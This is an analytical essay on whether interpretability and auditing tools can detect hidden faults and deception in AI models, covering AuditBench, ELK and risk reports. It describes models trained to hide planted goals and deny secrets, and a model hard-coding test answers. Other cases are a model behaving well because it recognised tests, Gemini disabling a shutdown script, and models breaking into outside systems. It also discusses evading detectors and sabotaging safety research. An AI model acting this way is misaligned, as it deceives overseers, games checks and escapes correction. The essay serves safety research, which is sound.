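Finding out whether a model has a hidden fault matters more to an overseer than describing every neuron. Researchers can test this skill by planting a fault and asking an investigator to find it without saying what it is. In one such test, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and three of four human teams discovered it. An AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the same goal in 13% of its attempts, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

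Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each in two ways, by training the model on examples of it or on invented documents about it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with good examples of not confessing alone or with those examples plus penalties for confessing.

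The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target model until it had written 25,000 tokens itself, then made ten guesses. Another model judged whether any of them was right. Using conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tools also worked from outside the target model. A helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the tools ran the target on all of them and returned the results to the investigator. This raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

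One of these tools made the target model write the user's side of a conversation. One target, which praised only Anthropic's researchers, wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator noticed this, compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. It had rarely found the behaviour through conversation alone.

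Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped only on the easiest targets:

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about it | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| Examples of it | Good examples only | +0.9 points |
| Documents about it | Also penalised confessions | −3.5 points |
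| Examples of it | Also penalised confessions | −3.8 points |

A tool could make things worse by distracting the investigating agent. Steering a model towards honesty, for example, often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the tool produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

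A more capable investigator might close some of that gap, so these results are a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 could do with internal tools. But the test was also easier than a real audit, because the agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed, whereas a real auditor has no answer key to pick out the right guess. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that when training plants a behaviour, the resulting behavioural changes are concentrated in a few directions in the model's weights. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be much more spread out.

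### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to investigate surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one of them, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and "floor" rounds down. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns 2 to 11. CHIVE's agent hypothesized that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

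An investigation consists of 5 to 15 experiments like this and costs about $1 to $2. Some cheaper models can run one for less than a tenth of that.

The researchers then used thousands of these experiments to test tools that read activations. They showed an agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Some agents could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these agents predicted better than agents that saw only the conversation. The result held for predictors from three companies, and it did not change when Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings.

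The tools usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but not that one caused the other. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

This is strong evidence that reading activations adds little, for now, to explanations of ordinary behaviour. It is not evidence against intervening inside a model. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded interventions, because an agent that could intervene would have been running the experiment instead of predicting its result. CHIVE's explanations identify what in the prompt leads to a behaviour, but they don't explain the mechanism. CHIVE also can't investigate a behaviour that never appears, so it has nothing to work on if a model behaves well whenever it might be in a test.

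### A model that teaches its user

In all these experiments, the model under study does nothing to help people understand it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose having the model teach people about itself. They call a method agentic interpretability if the model takes the initiative in helping someone understand it, does so over several turns of conversation, and keeps track of what that person knows. The person, in turn, comes to understand the model better.

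One of their hypothetical examples extends AlphaZero's wordless lessons to grandmasters. A version of AlphaZero that could hold a conversation might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. Researchers could measure success by whether the player predicts the program's moves in new positions, or plays better.

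This approach gives up completeness, because a conversation covers only the subjects that the teacher or the student brings up and could miss an important behaviour that neither mentions. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work, especially with models that might deceive. They also acknowledge that models often do not know why they behave as they do. Claude's account of carrying the one shows that a model willing to explain itself can still give a false explanation.

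For models that might deceive, Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers change a model's internal parts while it explains what is happening, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with whatever the researchers could see inside it. That would make lying harder for a model about as capable as its questioners, but a superintelligence might still lie easily. Kim and colleagues offer no experiment, even on a current model.

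### The diamond and the camera

An explainer can learn to give false answers even if it was trained only on true ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains how with a story about an AI that guards a diamond (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

The AI controls the machinery in a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Suppose one of them lets a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and steal the real one. The predicted video shows a diamond, so people approve the plan.

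To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the photograph into account. The information that people need is therefore somewhere in its activations. To get it out, they attach a reporter, a further set of layers that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on simple cases, where they know the answer. Two very different reporters could result:

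- A **direct translator** finds the predictor's own representation of where the diamond is and puts it into words.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

| What happens | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
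| A thief takes it behind a convincing photograph | Yes | No |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, because people can't label the third correctly. If all the labels are correct, both reporters get every training question right, so the training error gives no reason to prefer the honest one. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator has the lower training error. For example, if the people who label 10,000 videos are fooled by 20 of them, the direct translator disagrees with 20 labels and the human simulator with none.

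More cameras would help until a plan fooled them all. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. One was to reward a reporter for varied answers, since a human simulator would keep repeating that the diamond was safe. *ELK prize results* describes how that could fail. The reporter could vary its answers without becoming more honest by using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits what people can see.

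The argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, and they accept that direct translation may be the most natural thing for a reporter to learn, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening. Small experiments also provide some encouraging evidence. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to reply as if it knew that the user was a woman, but to deny knowing this when asked directly. Its activations clearly indicated "female" even while it refused to say so. However, the researchers knew the secret, and their auditor model received hints about it.

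The same problem arises when an AI system explains a model's reasons. In every case that people can check, an explainer that had only learned which explanations people accept would look exactly like one that reports the truth.

### Asking several explainers

Comparing explainers can expose mistakes that they don't share. The pooled auditing agents are an example. If a single agent succeeds 13% of the time, and ten agents work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

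1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

Someone still has to recognise the right answer among the ten, which is manageable when they can test for the suspected behaviour.

But agreement is poor evidence when the explainers share a weakness. Two human simulators would agree that the diamond was safe, because both copy the same mistaken person. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and similar human judgements, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Disagreement doesn't show which explainer is right, either. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, warns in *Returning to ARC* that people may become unable to tell AI assistants that have found a real threat from assistants that are "crying wolf".

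### Letting experiments mark the answers

Another approach is to score explanations by experiments instead of by how convincing people find them. Karvonen and colleagues trained models this way, asking them whether a particular change to a prompt would have altered their response and taking the correct answers from CHIVE's experiments. The models improved on new investigations and on a separate test that asked whether they would have answered differently without a hint. Because people's opinions of the answers did not affect the score, the training would not have rewarded models for imitating people's mistakes.

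When the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the results were weaker and mixed. Free-form explanations would be more useful because they could identify a cause that nobody had thought to ask about, but they are harder to score. Atkinson and Feucht cite a criticism by Huang and colleagues that many of the best-scoring neuron descriptions are extremely vague. Huang and colleagues suggest that explainers might do better to write in a more precise format, such as a programming language.

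Experiments could also help with the diamond. If the reporter's answer is that the image comes from a photograph, researchers could suppress the activations that supposedly represent the photograph and see whether the diamond disappears from the predicted video. But if the answer is that the diamond is safe, researchers could run this test only if they already suspected a photograph and knew where in the predictor to look.

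### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes explanations that an algorithm would read instead of a person. These explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The algorithm would use them to estimate how the network behaves, such as how often it would do something catastrophic.

The usual way to estimate how often a network produces a given output is to run it on many random inputs and count, but this fails for rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by counting would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

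For very simple networks, an estimate can come from the weights without any runs. Take one neuron with weights of 3 and 4, whose two inputs vary independently around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The weighted sum is also a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Replacing its negative values with zero gives an average activation of

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

Running the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically give an answer that was off by about 0.3.

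With more layers, the activations no longer follow independent bell curves. The Alignment Research Center's algorithm passes a summary of them, including how groups of neurons vary together, from layer to layer. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases it matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes estimated the probability of an event to within 30% when the event was a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect reliably with similar computation.

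These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates particular combinations of neurons that matter a great deal, and the algorithm's summaries would leave many of them out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a collection of small trained networks for testing better methods. One has 432 parameters, and ARC's *AlgZoo* states that merely matching random sampling on it would be "a major research breakthrough". GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

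Christiano's case for the plan assumes that everything a network does has an explanation of this kind, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered, but those patterns were far simpler than a language model. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers.

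Even if this succeeded, someone would still have to define what counts as catastrophic. The algorithm would estimate how often a detector raises the alarm, and a model cleverer than the detector might fool it, as the thief fools the camera. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a possible answer. Normally the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is one in the vault. If it makes that prediction for some other reason, an algorithm that had the explanation of the normal cases could flag the difference, without anyone translating the new reason into words. This approach also depends on finding explanations for trained networks.

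### What trust in an explainer can rest on

One way to justify trust in a large AI system could be a chain of checks, in which a small system that people understand checks a larger one, which then checks a still larger one. The first system is hard to find because the networks people understand best do simple tasks, such as adding hours on a clock or closing a quotation mark, and none of them can audit another system. Researchers do use auditors that are smaller than their targets, as in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, but nobody understands these auditors the way they understand the clock network. A weaker auditor may be less able to carry out a deception of its own, but it is also more likely to miss one by its target.

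People don't need to understand the AI that produces an explanation if they can check the explanation with a test they understand. Nobody has to trust CHIVE's agent about the names "max" and "min", because anyone can change the names, run Gemma 30 times and count the mistakes. Trust then rests on a small, understood test rather than on another AI. This is the best basis for trust available in 2026, but it covers only claims that someone can test.

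The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to extend this approach, in which an algorithm uses an explanation of a model to make estimates about it, to claims that nobody could test by running the model. People would understand the algorithm but not the explanation, and they would still need a reason to think the explanation was accurate. ARC does not require the algorithm to verify that accuracy. Instead, a separate program would build the explanation while the network trained, and ARC would aim to guarantee accurate estimates on average over many training runs. That guarantee would not cover an explanation supplied by the system under suspicion.

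Without such a method, people might rely on an explainer's track record. Thousands of correct answers are good evidence that it will answer similar questions correctly, but much weaker evidence that it will correctly describe a superintelligence's hidden aims, since a human simulator could have given the same answers.

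## How much understanding the safety of a superintelligence would require

An AI explainer that is usually right could be very useful or nearly useless, depending on what people need from it. An overseer might want any of the following, from the easiest to the hardest to provide:

- a useful warning signal, which sometimes reveals a problem that other checks miss
- a reliable detector of deception, which catches nearly every deceptive act and raises few enough false alarms for people to investigate them all
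- a proof that the system has no dangerous aim, which covers everything it might do, including in situations that nobody has tested

### Warning signals that already work

Interpretability can already provide warning signals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

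Subtracting a direction can have other effects, so the 8% is only a rough measure of how the model would behave outside a test. But it was enough to show that the 0% could not be trusted, and nobody had to work out how the model recognised tests. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues found a similar warning sign with natural language autoencoders before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, even though the autoencoders' output contained many false details.

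A warning signal is useful mainly when it appears. If it doesn't, the model may be safe or the method may have missed the problem.

### Ten thousand alarms

Suppose a model takes a million actions, of which 100 are deceptive. A detector catches 99% of the deceptive actions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

real alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

total = 10,098

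Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, checking them all would take one person about 1,700 hours. Most of the alarms are false because deception is rare. If half the actions were deceptive, 99% of the alarms would be real. With only 100 deceptive actions in a million, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest action in 10,000 for at least half its alarms to be real.

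A second detector with the same error rates could check the alarms from the first, but how much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes:

| Method | Alarms left | Real alarms | Deceptive actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10,098 | 99 | 1 |
| Two detectors with independent errors | about 198 | about 98 | about 2 |
| Two detectors with identical errors | 10,098 | 99 | 1 |

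Anthropic ran a two-stage search after its models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

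Finding all four is only weak evidence that the search was reliable. A search that caught 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). An earlier search missed one of the incidents because it covered only about 141,000 transcripts, which did not include the ones containing that incident. Internet access is also easier to look for than deception, which may leave nothing as recognisable as a web address.

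How reliable a detector has to be depends on what one missed action could do. If the detector misses each of the 100 deceptive actions with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

That chance is far too high if a single action could do irreversible damage, such as the model copying its own weights to a computer outside the company. But the chance that all 100 deceptions go undetected is practically zero, so a developer who would withdraw the model after one confirmed deception would almost certainly get the opportunity.

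Anthropic reasons similarly about reversible harm from its own models. It expects that a misaligned model would try to cause such harm more than once, that some attempts would be visible to a monitor, and that staff would catch at least one in time to respond. It makes a separate argument about irreversible harm.

This reasoning works best if the detector's misses are random. A superintelligence that understood the detector could choose to deceive people only when it expected the detector to miss the deception. The 99% detection rate that researchers had measured on planted examples would then not predict what share of its deceptions they would catch.

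### Training against the detector

Developers who have a deception detector may want to use it in training, by penalising the model whenever the detector raises an alarm. Training changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the penalty, so it can make the model honest or make it deceive people in ways the detector misses. In the second case, the alarms stop but the deception continues, and developers can no longer use the detector to find it.

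This can happen even if the model isn't trying to hide anything, just as a reporter trained on people's judgements can learn to copy their mistakes. A weaker form of the problem arises when developers train several models and release the one that raises the fewest alarms, since that model may be either the most honest or the hardest to interpret.

Developers can reduce the risk by reserving some detectors for testing and never training against them. But if they keep changing the training until a reserved detector finds nothing, they are gradually training against that one too.

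### Why a proof cannot have an unexplained remainder

Testing can show that a failure is rare, but not that it is impossible. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When p is one in a million, three million tests would find no failures about 5% of the time. So three million tests without a failure are good evidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, but only on inputs like those in the tests. A model that would misbehave only after it gained real control of a country's electricity grid could pass them all.

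Looking inside the model could settle the question in principle, but only if the explanation were very complete. Suppose an explanation predicts what a model does on 99.9% of inputs. The other 0.1% could contain a thousand dangerous behaviours that each occur on one input in a million. Improving the explanation's average accuracy would not rule them out, because behaviour this rare hardly affects the average.

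The explanation can leave something out if people can prove that the omitted part is too weak to matter. Suppose a model decides whether to leave a safety system on by comparing two scores, and split the difference between them into two parts:

score for "on" − score for "off" = explained part + remainder

If the explained part is always at least 5, and someone proves that the remainder is never below −2, the model will always leave the system on. Knowing that the remainder averages −0.1 is not enough, because it could be zero on nearly every input and −100 on one. Current explanations do not come with a proven limit on the remainder. For example, the reconstruction errors that researchers report for transcoders are averages.

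Even with a complete account of how a superintelligence works, people would need a definition of "dangerous aim" to check it against. A list of forbidden actions could leave out actions that the superintelligence thought of before people did.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal between a warning signal and a proof. He wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long term, he hoped for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as its weaknesses.

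Amodei argued that behaviour is poor evidence about a deceptive model, and compared relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. Researchers had also made recent progress. They had begun to trace circuits, and several teams, some using interpretability tools, had found a fault that colleagues had planted in a model.

The target was more ambitious than Amodei's own forecast. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he proposed restricting exports of advanced chips to China. If democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it for interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

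Amodei also thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers had identified about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, or about 3% of a billion. This estimate matters less if Cammarata is right that people can read a network's own neurons without extracting features first.

The published evidence from 2026 still falls well short of what the safety of a superintelligence would require. Tools that read or changed activations helped only on the easiest targets in AuditBench, and no published test shows that these tools reliably find most problems, even when people planted the problems.

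### Why Nanda expects no reliable detector

Nanda once agreed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but had come to doubt it by 2025. Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Without a major breakthrough, Nanda argues, neither interpretability nor testing from outside is likely to make people confident that they would catch a deceptive superintelligence.

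Nanda thought people were holding the two approaches to different standards. They rejected behavioural tests because a clever model could fake its behaviour, but overlooked comparable weaknesses in interpretability:

- The tools make errors and miss things.
- Besides some tidy structure, a model seems to contain a great many messy special rules. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidy part, but cannot be sure.
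- A capable system might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools could not read it.
- To show that deception is absent, researchers would need to know how much of a model they had to understand, and nobody knows whether 90% or 99.99% would be enough.

Nanda presents this as a forecast about research, not as a proof that reliable detection is impossible. Nanda also allows for one large exception: if many AI systems as capable as people worked on interpretability, they might find methods nobody can now foresee.

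In the meantime, Nanda recommends combining imperfect checks. If one check misses 10% of deceptive actions and another misses 20%, both miss only 2%, provided that their errors are independent. A probe that reads activations and a monitor that reads a model's writing are likely to fail for different reasons, so adding the probe can help even if it is less accurate. Probes also use little enough compute to run all the time, and they can pass suspicious cases to a check that uses more. This is a strong argument for using interpretability, but the 2% would rise towards 10% if a system found ways to evade both checks at once.

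### Pragmatic and ambitious research

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. The team tries the simplest method first, even if it does not involve looking inside the model.

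In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not need to identify a circuit, because changing the prompt tested the explanation directly.

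The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. The researchers had spent much of 2024 reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error without knowing how small it had to be, or what a smaller error would allow them to do. They learned more from comparing autoencoders with a simple probe on harmful requests.

A proxy task can mislead researchers too. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit statements such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a test but still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

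Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the work on weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious aim in the same month. Gao pointed out that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and gave two reasons to continue. First, when two explanations, such as honest and feigned cooperation, predict the same behaviour, understanding the mechanism may be the only way to tell which is right. Second, people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail on a new kind of model.

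The second reason matters especially for superintelligence, because nobody can test a method on one in advance. A good score on today's models is weak evidence about how the method would work on a superintelligence unless researchers know what the score depends on.

Critics of the pragmatic approach also worry that judging research by its immediate usefulness will displace the work that leads to understanding. One asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories before developing them. The DeepMind team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and few fundamental ideas would pass such a test.

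Part of this objection defines proxy tasks too narrowly. The DeepMind team accepts any prediction that could turn out to be wrong, so Gao and colleagues' correct prediction that their model would close long nested lists with too few brackets would count. The team also allows limited periods of free exploration and does not ask others to abandon the ambitious programme. The objection is stronger when applied to the whole field, because if every large laboratory preferred results within months, few people would be left to look for the complete accounts that a proof requires.

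By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved in the same direction, largely because of recent cyber incidents and less informative chains of thought. Anthropic had found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that developers want to predict how a change in training will affect a model's later behaviour.

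These reasons concern what Anthropic needs soon, whereas DeepMind's team was also disappointed with its earlier results. The two teams also work differently. According to the DeepMind researchers, Lindsey's team usually explores a strange behaviour freely until it understands it, and uses a practical task only as a final check. That leaves more room for unexpected discoveries, but it may depend on researchers having unusually good judgement about what to explore.

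### What present safety claims rest on

Anthropic already has to argue that its models are safe enough to use without a complete account of how they work. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable, unreleased model. The argument about misalignment begins with the claim that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that would expose them.

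Several of Anthropic's other claims depend on this one. The company has not seen severe hidden misalignment and concludes that there probably isn't any, which is reasonable only if it would have seen some. Let p be the chance that a model is misaligned, before anyone looks, and m the chance that a misaligned model would show no sign of it. If an aligned model never shows such signs, then after a search that finds nothing,

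chance of misalignment = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose p, the chance that a model is misaligned before we search it for signs of misalignment, is 10%. If the search would miss a misaligned model only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If it would miss one 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%. A superintelligence that wanted to hide would probably be much closer to the second case.

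Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also came to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

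The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it was published without redactions. The reviewers had no independent access to the models, so their doubts are about the quality of Anthropic's evidence and are not evidence that the models were misaligned.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited becomes weaker as models improve, and it cannot apply to a superintelligence. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes. Once models are capable enough to be dangerous, a developer will need another reason to be confident in their safety, and a lack of warning signs will not be enough.

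### Making the earlier systems safe

Nanda argues that interpretability can be worth having even if it does not work on a superintelligence, because it could help with the powerful systems that are likely to come first. Those systems could be dangerous themselves, but they should be easier to examine and control. If they are under control, they could help to invent better safety methods.

The first part of this argument is sound, because a method that prevents a catastrophe in 2027 is valuable even if it stops working in 2030. Catching a model in a serious deception could also change what people do next. Amodei thinks people disagree so sharply about AI deception partly because nobody has caught a model "red-handed" with deceitful thoughts in a real situation, and clear evidence from inside a model would be harder to dismiss than a theoretical argument.

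The hope that earlier systems will solve the problem for their successors is less secure, because people would have to trust the research those systems produce. People can rerun an experiment or check a proof, but it is difficult to tell whether an AI researcher has withheld its best idea. Anthropic's list of ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe includes models that sabotage safety research or put less than full effort into it. The company considers reduced effort unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, but accepts that it is hard to detect.

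Small risks would also add up over several generations of systems. If each of five generations has a 95% chance of being safe and of helping to make the next one safe, the chance that all five succeed is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Developers could improve these odds by stopping when their methods no longer work, if they can tell when that happens. They can plant faults in each new model and check whether their tools still find them. This would reveal some failures in the tools, though an aim that a model deliberately hides may be harder to find than a planted fault.

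They may also have little time between generations of AI systems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Systems that speed up safety research may also speed up the development of their successors, and people would gain time only if the safety research advanced faster than that development.

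Nanda sees three options if no reliable method exists when a superintelligence becomes possible. People could decide not to build it, rely on earlier AI systems to find a better method, or go ahead without reliable safeguards and accept the risk.
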